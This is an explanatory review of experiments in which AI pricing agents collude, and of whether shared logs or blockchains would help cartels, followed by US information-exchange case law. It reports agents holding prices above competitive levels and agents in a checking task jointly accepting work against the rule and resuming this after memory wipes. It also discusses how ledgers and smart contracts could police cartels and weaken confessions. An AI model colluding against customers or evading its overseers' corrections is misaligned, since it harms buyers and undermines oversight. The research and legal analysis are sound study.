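Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether collusion survives when the two sellers differ. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter open model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In each round, an agent saw its own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices for up to the last 100 rounds. It also saw the pricing plan it had written the round before, but not the formula for demand. Each condition had ten runs, which ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

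Two agents told to value future profit at δ = 0.95 settled at $1.80 on average, 22% above the competitive price. Two agents told to care only about the current round settled at the competitive price. A patient agent facing an impatient one ended up 10% above the competitive price.

In another condition, both agents were patient but one could not see its rival's prices. The average price fell to about $1.58, or 7% above the competitive price. In a typical run, the less-informed agent kept its price at $1.60 and did not follow when its rival tried a higher one. The rival then charged $1.55 and took some of the other agent's customers.

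This result fits the theory. In Keppo and colleagues' model, a seller can be trusted only if its rival is likely to notice a price cut. The condition has the same form as Overgaard and Møllgaard's rule for four sellers, δ ≥ 3/(3 + p), where p is the chance of detection. The seller that can see is therefore the threat to the agreement, because its rival cannot see what it does, and that seller did the undercutting in the experiment.

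The result was less clear when Keppo and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, in five runs per condition. Prices averaged 57% above the competitive level when both agents saw everything and 42% above when one did not. Both averages are higher than the monopoly price, which would maximize the sellers' joint profit, so hiding the rival's prices from one agent mainly brought prices closer to that level. No condition in the study hid prices from both sellers, although a ban on sharing price data would do that.

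GPT-5-mini also responded strongly to an instruction to avoid collusion that did not explain how to do so. Two patient agents with this instruction charged about $1.04, barely above cost and far below the competitive price, so they gave up profit that ordinary competitors would have earned. When one agent could not see its rival's prices, the same instruction brought the average price to $1.44, close to the competitive price. The effect may not carry over to other settings, as *Institutional AI* found such an instruction unreliable when agents chose quantities instead of prices.

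### How many sellers, and which models

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient agents, and reported that more sellers make collusion harder. But they measured every price against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The same demand formula gives lower competitive prices for more sellers, about $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Using these lower benchmarks changes how much collusion their results show.

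| Sellers | Average price | Published rise, measured against $1.47 | Rise against the competitive price for that many sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers charged $2.00, the monopoly price for three. Four sellers raised the price by about as much as two did, but took much longer to settle. Five sellers did not settle within 1,000 rounds, and their figure is the average of the lowest price in the last round, so it understates what customers paid. Adding sellers made prices less stable, but it restored competition less than the published percentages suggest.

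Collusion mostly failed when a language model faced a Q-learning program, and prices stayed 2% to 8% above the competitive level. The Q-learning program had already trained against a copy of itself, and its prices changed too erratically for the language model to settle on a stable price. But pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one barely lowered prices.

Which company's model sets the price can matter more than the number of sellers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran four-seller markets with the cheapest current models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Lee tried eleven mixes of these models, with 20 runs per mix and 200 rounds per run. Every agent saw all four sellers' prices for the last 20 rounds, its own sales and profits, and two short notes it had written to itself.

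Lee measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the profit that competing sellers would earn and 1 is the monopoly profit. Markets with four Claude agents averaged 0.79 and markets with four Gemini agents 0.72. Four DeepSeek agents reached only 0.24, often after a series of one-cent price cuts. Four GPT agents averaged −0.15 because their prices drifted to an average of $2.62, well above the monopoly price of $2.05, and drove customers out of the market.

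All these agents had the same complete view of each other's prices, so transparency alone cannot explain whether they colluded. Mixing models did not reliably help customers. Markets with two or four kinds of model averaged 0.31 and markets with one kind averaged 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents reached 0.92, the highest of any mix. Markets with one agent of each model averaged 0.02, and half of them ended near the competitive price.

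Lee attributes much of this to each model's opening price. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00 and every Claude agent at $2.50, in every run. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds until these agents nearly stopped changing them, so the final price depended on the opening price. But in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at $3.00, where each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable, cooperative outcome.

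After the first 30 rounds, a Gemini agent that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude agent 18%, even though every agent's price table showed the undercutting. DeepSeek agents took advantage of this. In markets with two Gemini agents, they charged about six cents less than the Gemini agents and earned considerably more. In Stigler's theory, sellers want to see price cuts so that they can punish them, but these agents kept prices high largely through inertia. Under a strict definition of collusion that requires punishment, some of these markets weren't collusive, although the customers paid nearly as much as they would have paid a cartel.

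### Hiding the prices from both sellers

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, changed what both sellers could see. At first, two agents in the standard two-seller market set their prices each round after reading a detailed, round-by-round history that included the rival's prices. They charged about the monopoly price. The researchers then changed one feature at a time and ran each version five times.

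- Making the agents choose from a fixed list of 21 prices, or give a probability for each price on the list, left prices at the monopoly level.
- Hiding the rival's prices cut the rise above the competitive price roughly in half.
- Replacing the detailed history with a summary had about the same effect, but keeping a shorter detailed history did not lower prices.
- Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history together lowered prices further.

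Prices were lowest when the agents chose probabilities for different prices instead of a single price, and decided only once every 50 rounds, on top of all this. Prices were then above the competitive price by only 13% of the gap between it and the monopoly price. Individual runs varied widely, so Bichler and colleagues treat the sizes of these effects as rough.

The effect of summaries matters for shared records because a summary can hide the order of price changes, even if it includes the rival's prices. A detailed history lets an agent see, for example, that a rival cut its price two rounds after the agent cut its own. With detailed histories and visible prices, the agents discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their notes, using phrases about avoiding price wars or holding a high price as an anchor. With summaries and hidden prices, they discussed the rival in only 3% to 6% of their notes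 and wrote instead about which prices had sold well. The notes may not reflect how a model arrived at its price, but they changed along with the prices.

Hiding prices worked less well when the two agents had different designs. Bichler and colleagues tested this in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and tied sellers split them. Both agents were based on Gemini 3 Flash, but one received a detailed history and its rival's prices, while the other received summaries. When the agent with summaries could also see its rival's prices, customers paid 0.356 on average, just under the price cap of 0.36. When it could not, they paid 0.26 on average, still about twice the top of the competitive range (about 0.13).

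The agent that couldn't see its rival's prices could work out from its own sales that customers were still buying at high prices. It could do so only because the better-informed agent kept returning to prices near the maximum, and a seller just below it got all the customers. The less informed agent earned 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. Stigler's sellers also had to learn about their rivals from their own sales, but he expected them to use the evidence to catch price cuts, while here it helped an agent discover how high it could set its price. Each of these markets had only one run of 300 rounds, so a second run might have turned out differently.

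Bichler and colleagues avoid calling any of this collusion, partly because the word has a legal meaning. They also haven't shown that the high prices were stable in the sense of Tirole's theory, meaning that no seller can gain by changing its strategy alone.

### Letting sellers talk to each other

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) varied whether sellers could message each other. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices, and the market matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. Five buyers and five sellers, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, traded metal for 30 rounds. A lot cost each seller $80 and was worth $100 to each buyer, so the competitive price was $90. All the agents saw the bids, asks and results of earlier rounds. Each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers in ten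 of the sessions, but not in ten others.

When sellers could message each other, they asked for prices above $90, and their asking prices grew more alike as the session went on. Their private reasoning also showed more attempts to coordinate. Trades averaged $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, a small difference with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Sellers who could message each other also made less total profit, about $451 against $613, possibly because they lost sales by holding out for higher prices. The profit comparison is even less certain than the price comparison.

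A message from the chief executive had a bigger effect. It warned the sellers that they would lose their jobs unless they kept profit margins healthy, and the average trade price rose to $96.26. The agents could already send messages and see all the trades, so the pressure changed how they used the same information.

### Programs that compete harder with more information

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz, 2022) reports the clearest opposite result. In its experiment, Q-learning programs bid against each other for items such as advertising space. In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid, the programs learned to bid well below what the items were worth to them, which harms the seller. When the researchers told the programs the lowest bid that would have won each auction, bidding became more competitive. Google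 gave bidders this information when it moved its advertising auctions to the first-price format.

Suppose an item is worth 100 euros to a program that bids 30 and loses. If the program sees only its own result, it learns that a bid of 30 earned nothing this time. It has to bid 45 to find out what 45 would earn, and it may rarely do that once it has settled into low bids. If it also learns that 41 would have won, it can calculate that 45 would have earned 55 euros and 60 would have earned 40. With this information after each auction, it can correct its estimates for every possible bid, so when both programs bid low, each soon finds that a slightly higher bid would earn more.

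Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low bids to the winner's incentive to beat its rival by only one bid increment, which helps the programs return to low bids after experimenting. Second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, lack this incentive, and the programs did not learn to bid low in them.

Learning programs behaved similarly in Bichler and colleagues' harsher market. A seller that knows its rival's price, its own costs and how customers choose can work out what any other price would have earned. Two programs that used this information reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds. Programs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 rounds, and some took millions. The programs differed in other ways too, so information may not explain the whole gap. One program that learned only from its own profits still charged close to the highest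 allowed price after ten million rounds against a copy of itself.

The difference seems to come from how a program uses its rival's price. Programs like these use it to work out the price that would have earned the most, which in this market is slightly below the rival's. Agents based on language models often wrote in their notes that a price cut would raise profit now but lead the rival to cut its prices later, and they sometimes decided against a cut for that reason. Collusion depends on anticipating the rival's reaction, and a record of prices helps the agents do so.

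Sellers that use the same record in these two ways can also compete in one market. In a single run, a language-model agent kept its prices high while a learning program with full information stayed one or two steps below and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 of the 300 rounds, the language-model agent stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell to about 0.19. A shared record could therefore help lower prices if enough sellers used programs that simply undercut. But sellers would have little reason to choose such programs if rivals responded by cutting prices too.

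### When agents cannot forget

A permanent record keeps information for longer as well as showing it to more readers. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) gives some idea of what this could mean, though its experiment is about checking work rather than setting prices. Two agents each inspect a piece of computer code and then judge whether the other inspected it correctly. They may accept the other's work only after reading the complete log of what it did, which is at least 2,000 characters long. But they can send each other only two messages of 200 characters, which is too little to share the log, so the rule always requires them to reject. The reward usually favours accepting, because the work is usually correct. Cahyono counts a round as collusive when both agents accept anyway.

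The experiment covered GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For each model, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs that had begun to collude, then continued each pair from the same saved point under different conditions, so that the pair could be compared with itself.

Agents kept colluding after a notice that rewards had stopped. Both agents in a pair still accepted in 56% of rounds for GPT-6-Luna, 100% for DeepSeek and 97% for Gemini. In pairs that had never received a reward, both agents accepted in no rounds. Replacing one agent with a fresh copy ended the pair's collusion if the reward had also stopped, because the new agent always rejected. The remaining agent still accepted in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model.

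If the reward continued, collusion often returned when one agent stayed and the other was replaced. Pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents colluded again within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Gemini pairs did so in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded again in all runs, whether one or both agents were new.

After the reward stopped, erasing both agents' entire memory ended collusion in every case, but erasing part of it usually didn't. The GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped colluding when Cahyono erased their old messages, while the DeepSeek pairs kept colluding whichever part he erased. The Gemini pairs were less likely to keep colluding without the messages, and losing anything else hardly affected them.

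This suggests a problem with any record that nobody can erase. An operator who discovers two agents colluding can wipe their memories, but this may achieve little if both can then read their old dealings in a shared log. A newcomer could read them too, whereas the fresh agents in the main experiment saw no past dealings. In a small pilot in the same paper, GPT-6-Luna agents traded in the double auction designed by Agrawal and colleagues. After Cahyono wiped the sellers' memories, the sellers read the public record of trades and kept asking the same price. But only one of the five sessions had a price clearly above the competitive level, and no seller in that market could gain much by charging less. The pilot therefore shows that agents can recover a price from a public record, but not that a cartel can survive this way.

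How far back the agents read may affect collusion more than how long the record is kept. In another small test, with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, Cahyono let the agents see only their most recent rounds after the reward stopped. Those that saw the last two rounds stopped colluding at once. Those that saw the last five stopped within a few rounds, as the rewarded period dropped out of view. Pairs with their full history kept colluding in 72% of rounds. A log can keep old entries for an auditor without showing them all to the agents, although agents with access to the log might look them up.

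Replacing a colluding agent with a fresh one doesn't always restore competition among sellers either. In a pilot with two GPT-6-Luna agents in Calvano's market, fresh agents opened near the highest price they could charge and above the monopoly price. The replacement therefore ended the agreement by raising prices.

One of Cahyono's results favours fuller records. Once the agents could send complete logs, they read them and rejected nearly all of the faulty work that Cahyono had planted. Pairs that had been colluding rejected it about as reliably as new pairs. But the colluding pairs had been breaking a rule that they could not follow without complete logs. Sellers who keep prices high do so for a different reason, which a complete record would not remove.

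### No experiment with a common log

The table shows what the agents could see in the main market, auction and shared-task experiments, and which part of that information the researchers changed.

| Experiment | Participants | What they could see | What the researchers changed about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keppo and colleagues | 2 to 5 sellers | Own results and rivals' prices, up to 100 rounds | Hid the rival's prices from one of two sellers |
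| Lee | 4 sellers | Own results and all prices, last 20 rounds | Nothing |
| Bichler and colleagues | 2 to 4 sellers | Own results and rivals' prices, in detail or summarised | Hid rivals' prices, and replaced details with a summary |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 5 sellers, 5 buyers | Bids, asks and trades | Allowed or blocked messages between sellers |
| Banchio and Skrzypacz | Q-learning bidders | Own results | Added the lowest winning bid |
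| Cahyono | 2 agents checking each other's work | Their whole shared history | Deleted some or all of it |

None of these experiments gives competing sellers a shared log that they can all write to and read. The closest is the double auction, where sellers have a public record of trades and a message channel, but nobody checks the promises and suggestions they send.

In the other markets, the simulation itself records every price, so sellers cannot enter false figures. They also cannot hide discounts, because each charges every customer the same price. These experiments therefore cannot show whether agents would report honestly to a log, notice a rival that did not, or use the customer names and delivery records that helped real cartels. A direct test would allow secret discounts and compare groups of sellers with and without a log that exposes the discounts. It would also need a market where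 fresh agents compete, since otherwise high prices would be weak evidence about the log's effect.

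## What would a shared tamper-evident log add to a group of colluding agents?

Without a direct test, evidence about what a shared log would do for colluding sellers has to come from theory and from the records that real cartels kept. Levenstein and Suslow write in *Cartel bargaining and monitoring* that communication helps with all of a cartel's main tasks. Many cartels enforced their agreements surprisingly well using sales figures that members reported themselves, which limits how much a better record could add.

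### Cartels that relied on their members' own figures

In the early 1990s, the five main makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, agreed on prices and on how many tons each company could sell. Every month, the companies reported their sales by phone or mail to Kanji Mimoto of the Japanese company Ajinomoto, who prepared a scorecard for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A company that had exceeded its quota had to buy lysine from those that had fallen short. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) reports that some members lied to avoid these purchases. One later told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading figures. Ajinomoto itself hid 3,500 tons, about 5% of its 1992 quota, from the cartel's auditors, but the agreement still largely worked.

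Citric acid makers ran a similar scheme in the same years, with independent Swiss auditors checking the reports. The method is much older. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country that produced more than its quota paid 4 dollars into a common fund for each extra ton, and a country that produced less received 2 dollars for each missing ton.

Harrington and Skrzypacz explain why a company that has secretly undercut the others might report its extra sales, even though it will have to pay for them. Suppose everyone knows the cafés buy 12,000 loaves a month. If a bakery sells 4,000 loaves and reports 3,000, the reports add up to 11,000. The others cannot tell who lied, but they know somebody did, and they can threaten to stop colluding whenever the total is wrong. Bakeries that care enough about future profit will then report truthfully, and the payments take away what they would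 gain by undercutting. If nobody knows the total in advance, the others may mistake a false report for a weak month. Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that truthful reports and high prices can last even then, provided demand is not too volatile.

In their model, a price cut only moves customers from one seller to another. In *Information exchange in cartels*, the sellers' products differ and a price cut also raises the industry's total sales. The total usually varies much less than any one seller's sales, so an unexpected jump is a good sign that somebody has cut prices. Publishing an accurate total can therefore raise profits nearly to the monopoly level in a market where sellers could otherwise hardly collude. A false total would be much less useful, because a seller that cuts its price could hide the cut by leaving out its extra sales.

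This gives a cartel a reason to pay for audits. The Swiss consulting firm AC-Treuhand audited the lysine companies' sales, and makers of sorbates (food preservatives) checked each other's reports against the export figures they had given the government. But auditors depend on the company's own books, as Ajinomoto's hidden tons showed. Auditors also know about the cartel and could report it.

### What a log would improve

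A complete log would contain every sale, whereas the Danish authority's newsletter covered two grades of concrete in one month of each quarter. A cheating seller could no longer hide discounts in an unrecorded product or month, and the others could see who had won which customer and punish only that seller. But if the sellers had divided the market among themselves, the log would also help a cheat decide where to undercut the others, as Sugaya and Wolitzky found.

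A log that is hard to alter could replace part of the audit, because a member could not easily revise last month's sales after learning that it was over its quota. But the original entry could still be false. Catalini and Tucker (2018), in *Antitrust and Costless Verification*, describe the same limit for blockchains, which are shared logs that many computers copy and extend under common rules, without a central operator. In their example, a system that tracks newborn babies can keep a perfect digital record of a baby's movements without showing whether the tag is on the right baby. AI agents that trade in data or computing time might have this problem less often, since their product is digital.

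An immediate log lets the others notice a price cut sooner. Under the condition δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n, with a monthly discount factor of 0.95, up to 7 sellers can collude if they notice after three months, 20 if they notice after one month, and 585 if they notice after a day. In practice, 585 sellers could not agree on a price, and faster detection doesn't reduce the gain from cheating when a single price cut wins a year's contract. But where orders are small and steady, faster detection could make collusion possible in markets with far more sellers than a traditional cartel has.

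If the log is also machine-readable, a program can compare every entry with the agreed price and react at once, even across thousands of products. This works only for terms that the sellers can express as numbers. A seller that keeps to the price could still compete by delivering faster or repairing faulty goods for free.

### How keeping the ledger reveals demand

Sellers may learn something useful from the log even if no one records prices in it. *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (Cong and He, 2018) starts from the fact that a ledger without a central operator needs participants to confirm that each entry is true. When an exporter ships wine to a customer, for example, the port, the shipping company and other exporters might all report whether it arrived in good condition.

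Any of these record-keepers might gain from a false entry. Suppose that a record-keeper gains an amount b if the ledger ends up wrong, and that lying costs it an amount h, perhaps in lost reputation. If K record-keepers have equal influence, one lie changes the result with a probability of only 1/K. Telling the truth is then the better choice when

b/K ≤ h.

If b is 100 euros and h is 5 euros, the ledger needs at least 20 record-keepers. Adding more makes the ledger more reliable, but more companies then learn about each transaction. Encryption only partly solves this, because a record-keeper asked to confirm an encrypted sale still learns that a sale took place.

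Cong and He then put such a ledger into a market like Tirole's. Two established sellers quote prices privately, and buyers come in each period with probability λ. Without a ledger, the sellers have to start a price war whenever one of them has no customers, as in Tirole's model. With a ledger, both sellers are record-keepers, so a seller with no customers knows that its rival undercut it if it receives requests to confirm sales, and that there were no buyers if it receives none. The sellers then need a price war only when one of them has cheated.

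If n sellers are identical and a price war never ends, Cong and He's conditions for collusion reduce to

δ ≥ (n − 1)/(nλ) without the ledger, and

δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − 1 + λ) with it.

The table gives the resulting minimum discount factors. The last column assumes three sellers because the ledger also makes it easier for a new competitor to enter.

| Chance that buyers come in a period | Two sellers, no ledger | Two sellers, ledger | Three sellers, ledger |
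|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | no collusion | 0.71 | 0.83 |

### Why a ledger also lets competitors in

In Cong and He's model of an ordinary market, buyers don't know whether a newcomer can deliver. An honest newcomer stays out because a fraud would make the same promises. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out agreed terms automatically, solves this by paying the seller only if the ledger records a delivery. A fraud gains nothing by offering such a contract, so an honest newcomer can enter and compete.

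In the table, whether this gain outweighs the harm seems to depend on how often buyers come. If they come in nine periods out of ten, the sellers learn little from the ledger, and a third seller makes collusion harder than it was before. If they come in fewer than two periods out of three, three sellers with a ledger can collude more easily than two without one. Cong and He prove that if sellers are patient enough, every outcome possible without the ledger remains possible with it, and the ledger adds some that are better for buyers and some that are worse. The model does not predict which outcome the sellers will reach, only whether they could collude.

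Mistakes in the ledger hurt newcomers more than colluding sellers. Suppose that the ledger records a delivery correctly with probability ψ (psi), that the product costs μ (mu) to make, and that a newcomer can afford to lose L if the ledger records a failure. It can then prove its honesty only if

ψ > (μ + L)/(μ + 2L).

A newcomer with a cost of 2 euros that can afford to lose 2 euros needs a ledger that is right more than 67% of the time. If it can afford to lose only 50 cents, the ledger must be right more than 83% of the time. The colluding sellers need to know only whether buyers came. When there are many sales to confirm, they can tell this from the confirmation requests, even if many of the delivery records are wrong.

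Cong and He therefore propose separating the ledger's users from its record-keepers. Sellers could still sign smart contracts with their customers, but they would not receive requests to confirm other sellers' deliveries. However, experienced sellers are often the best judges of whether a competitor has delivered properly.

### Penalties without a price war

A company can sue a partner that breaks a lawful contract, but no court will enforce a price-fixing agreement. A cartel can punish a cheat with a price war, but that also costs the members who kept to the agreement money. *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (Schrepel, 2019) describes how a smart contract could punish only the cheat. In one of its hypothetical cases, four companies each deposit ten digital tokens, and the contract redistributes them according to how each company behaves. In another, a company that sells 20% below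 the agreed price for more than a week automatically loses access to the shared blockchain.

Quick detection would allow such deposits to be small. In the earlier example of four bakeries that share a monopoly profit of 12,000 euros a month, a bakery that undercuts the rest gains about 9,000 extra in a month, or 300 in a day. If the log exposed the undercutting within a day, the threat of losing a deposit of slightly more than 300 euros would deter even an owner who cared nothing about future profit. Cong and He similarly find that a contract that transfers a cheat's profit to the other sellers could sustain collusion however little the sellers valued future profit. They add that competition authorities could easily detect such a contract and ban it.

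Automatic penalties may also solve the wrong problem, since changing business conditions caused more trouble than cheating did for the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 review. Schrepel acknowledges that smart contracts adapt badly to events the people who wrote them did not foresee. He suggests putting only part of an agreement into code, but the members would then have to trust each other about the rest. He also cites evidence that cartels become less stable after they punish a member. An automatic fine for a price cut that everyone considers justified could start a quarrel that breaks up the cartel.

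### Would members still confess?

Authorities rely heavily on leniency laws to find cartels. Schrepel expects blockchains to reduce confessions in several ways. Encryption and accounts without real names would make members less afraid of discovery. If each member could read only part of the ledger, none might have enough evidence to trade for immunity. A smart contract could also end a company's participation automatically, for instance when a rival's sales rose by more than 30%. On a private blockchain, the members could agree to delete the data.

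Leniency applications in Europe had already fallen from 46 in 2014 to 24 in 2016, so blockchains would add to an existing decline. Schrepel is not very worried, because a contract that dissolves a cartel also ends the illegal conduct. This seems too optimistic, since the members would keep their profits and could start again later. Schrepel himself notes that in Europe, private damages claims that follow an authority's decision would probably disappear.

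A shared log could also make confessing easier. If every member can read the whole log, any of them can give the competition authority signed and dated records of what the others did, which are stronger evidence than one person's memory of a meeting. A cartel can prevent this by limiting what each member sees, but then members can't monitor each other as closely.

Catalini and Tucker warn that the members of a private blockchain could rewrite the log before investigators obtain it, or destroy the encryption keys. Rewriting is risky because anyone who kept an old copy of the log, or even an old hash, could expose the change by comparing it with the new version. A member considering a confession would have good reason to keep one.

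Catalini and Tucker worry most that a decentralised network may have no company for an authority to prosecute. Bitcoin's creators have stayed anonymous, and the people who run such networks live in many countries. This matters most when the operators of a network collude. Bakeries or fuel companies that fix prices through a blockchain still sell under their own names, so the authority at least knows whom to investigate, though a record of their prices and sales might not prove that they had agreed on anything.

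### Logs that engineers have designed for AI agents

The agent logs described in the first section record some information that could help colluding sellers, though the logs were not designed for exchanging prices. The table compares three of them.

| Design | What it records | Who can read it | What colluding sellers could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Clients' scores for agents, with optional proof of payment | Anyone | Which clients paid which rival |
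| LogAct | Each agent's actions, before the agent carries them out | Agents on the same team, among others | A rival's price cut before it takes effect, if rivals shared their logs |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | Signed entries, with details only as hashes | Each organisation, with auditors able to confirm details | Possibly the number and timing of deals, if rivals could see the entries |

Stigler's sellers looked at which customers had moved and to whom. In ERC-8004, proof of payment would show them this directly. The proof is optional, though, so a cheat could ask its new client to leave it out, and the client might agree in return for a discount. A cartel could also punish a member that undercut the rest by arranging for the cartel's clients to give it low scores.

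If competing sellers gave each other access to their LogAct logs, they could match a price cut before any customer had seen it, so a seller who broke the agreement would gain nothing. But in a bidding ring, the same access would reveal the designated winner's bid to the losers, which the contractors in Kumatori took great care to prevent.

Recording hashes would hide prices from competitors, but Cong and He's argument still applies. If rivals can see when entries arrive, they can distinguish a busy month from a quiet one, so a seller that has lost customers can tell whether demand fell.

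### Does the log help a cartel as much as an honest group?

A program that compares log entries with an agreed rule works the same way whether the rule requires delivery by noon or forbids selling bread below 3 euros. It doesn't check how the rule affects the cafés, so in this respect the log helps sellers who collude against the cafés as much as sellers who cooperate to serve them.

The bakery and the café can enforce a delivery time with a record that only they see, but the bakeries can enforce a minimum price only if they see each other's sales. A log therefore helps a cartel only if rivals can learn from it. In Cong and He's model, rivals learn from the log because they help to keep it.

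A log that rivals can read may be more useful to a cartel than to honest partners, who already have courts and written contracts. But the difference may be small for AI agents that make many tiny purchases from strangers abroad, since nobody would sue over a few cents. The log might be the only practical way for these agents to hold the other side to its promise.

### Selling outside the log

A cartel member could avoid detection by making its secret sales off the ledger. Cong and He consider this a limited problem in a footnote. Buyers who leave the ledger lose the protection of a smart contract, and sellers may find it hard to move business on and off the ledger.

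The first point is weak for established sellers. If a café values the guarantee at 10 cents a loaf, a bakery has to offer a discount 10 cents larger. It can easily afford that when the cartel price is a euro above the competitive one. A café that has bought from the same bakery for years may not value the guarantee at all. Cong and He accept that the objection is relevant because the incumbents in their model already have a good reputation.

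The other bakeries would still see, though, that a regular café had stopped ordering through the log. They would then face Stigler's problem again and have to decide whether a discount explains the loss. The log would still help the cartel, because a gap in a nearly complete log is easier to notice than a gap in self-reported sales figures.

### Buyers and newcomers as readers

Openness could also work against the cartel. In Catalini and Tucker's optimistic case, blockchains reduce the power of large digital platforms. Amazon can see how every seller on its site is doing and use this to decide which products to sell itself, whereas on a shared ledger everyone has the same data. Users can also switch networks easily, because if they dislike how the operators run one, they can copy its code and entire history and start another.

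These arguments are mainly about a platform's power over its users. Collusion among sellers is a different problem, and data shared with everyone also reaches the sellers. Open records do show newcomers where profits are unusually high, and buyers' agents could use them to find the cheapest seller, but this helps only if newcomers can enter the market and buyers can switch sellers.

Buyers and newcomers get neither benefit from a ledger that only its members can read. Catalini and Tucker counted 40 industry groups that had formed within six months to develop shared blockchains, most of them in financial services. They warn that repeated contact in such groups could help competitors collude, and that members could cite confidentiality to limit who sees the data.

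## What may competitors tell each other under competition law?

Competition law does not forbid sellers from charging the same high price. If the bakeries all ask 3 euros a loaf because each has learned that undercutting never pays, they break no US or EU competition rule, however much the cafés lose. The law tackles such tacit collusion mainly by restricting practices that make it easier. One is information exchange, the legal term for rivals passing commercial data to each other, directly or through a third party such as a trade association.

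An authority can use an exchange of information against sellers in two ways. It can present the exchange as evidence that they agreed on prices. If the bakers phoned each other on the evening before every price rise, the calls would help to prove a cartel, and the offence would be the price agreement. Or it can treat the exchange as an offence in itself. The bakers might have agreed only to send each other their delivery sheets, and the authority would argue that this alone weakened competition. The exchange is often easier to prove than a price agreement, because regular reports leave records, while cartels try to hide what they decided.

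Companies can sue their suppliers for price-fixing and unlawful information exchange in the same case. In July 2026, Pepsi and three other food companies made both claims against American sugar refiners. According to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026), they allege that the refiners have used a market analyst since 2019 to pass each other non-public prices and supply figures.

Some sellers have proposed exchanging information as part of an open agreement on prices. In the 1990s, shipping lines with about 70% of the container trade between northern Europe and the United States agreed on common rates. They planned an "Enforcement Authority" that could read all of a line's documents, interview its staff and fine it 100,000 to 150,000 dollars for breaking the pricing rules. As Overgaard and Møllgaard recount, the European Commission prohibited the agreement in 1998 and fined the lines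 273 million euros. A court annulled the fine in 2003 because the lines had notified the Commission of their cooperation, but it accepted that the original agreement conflicted with EU rules.

### Lumber, flooring, boxes and plasterboard

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to fix prices as illegal whatever its effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. In four rulings between 1921 and 1978, the Supreme Court worked out which standard applies to exchanges of information between competitors.

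*American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921) concerned the "Open Competition Plan" of a hardwood makers' association. Its 365 participants produced about a third of the country's hardwood. They reported every sale daily, with a copy of the invoice, and the association could audit their reports. It sent them a weekly list of sales with the prices and the buyers' names. Its manager also urged members not to produce too much, and prices rose steeply in 1919. The Court found the plan unlawful by six votes to three, reasoning that genuine competitors do not report the smallest details of their business to each other. Justice Brandeis, dissenting, thought the law did not require rivals to compete blindly.

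Four years later, the makers of maple flooring won *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925). The case involved 22 companies with about 70% of the market. Their association circulated average costs, freight rates, and figures on past sales and stocks. By the time of the trial, it no longer identified individual members' figures, and it did not name customers. The statistics also appeared in trade journals that most buyers read. The government argued that members could add the freight rates to the average cost and all arrive at the same price, but it had no proof that they had agreed to do so.

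The lumber companies could see who had sold what to whom, which is the information Stigler's sellers lacked, and their association told them what to do with the data. The flooring makers could not see who had sold what to whom, and their customers could read the same figures they did. The number of sellers cannot explain why the two cases ended differently, because the flooring makers were fewer and held a larger share of their market.

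*United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) made explicit that exchanging price information could itself be an offence. The case involved eighteen makers of cardboard boxes, which shipped about 90% of the boxes from plants in the south-eastern United States. When asked, they usually told each other the last price they had charged or quoted a particular customer, expecting the same in return. They had not agreed to charge any particular price, new makers kept entering the market, and prices were drifting down. The Supreme Court still ruled against the companies, because the exchange had kept prices within a narrow range in a market where a few sellers dominated and the boxes were interchangeable. Three justices dissented, doubting that the government had shown any harm in a market that was so easy to enter.

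In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), plasterboard makers had phoned each other to check what price a rival was offering a particular customer. Federal law restricted charging customers different prices but allowed a seller to match a competitor's offer in good faith, and the companies claimed they were only checking whether their customers had told the truth. Buyers also invent offers in Stigler's account, so the problem was real, but the Supreme Court did not accept it as an excuse for comparing prices. The Court did say that exchanging prices is not always harmful and can make a market more competitive, so courts should consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Exchanging current prices carries the greatest risk.

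After *Gypsum*, an American court applies the rule of reason to an exchange of information if it finds no agreement on prices. If the exchange helps to prove such an agreement, the court condemns the agreement without weighing any benefits.

### The safety zone and its withdrawal

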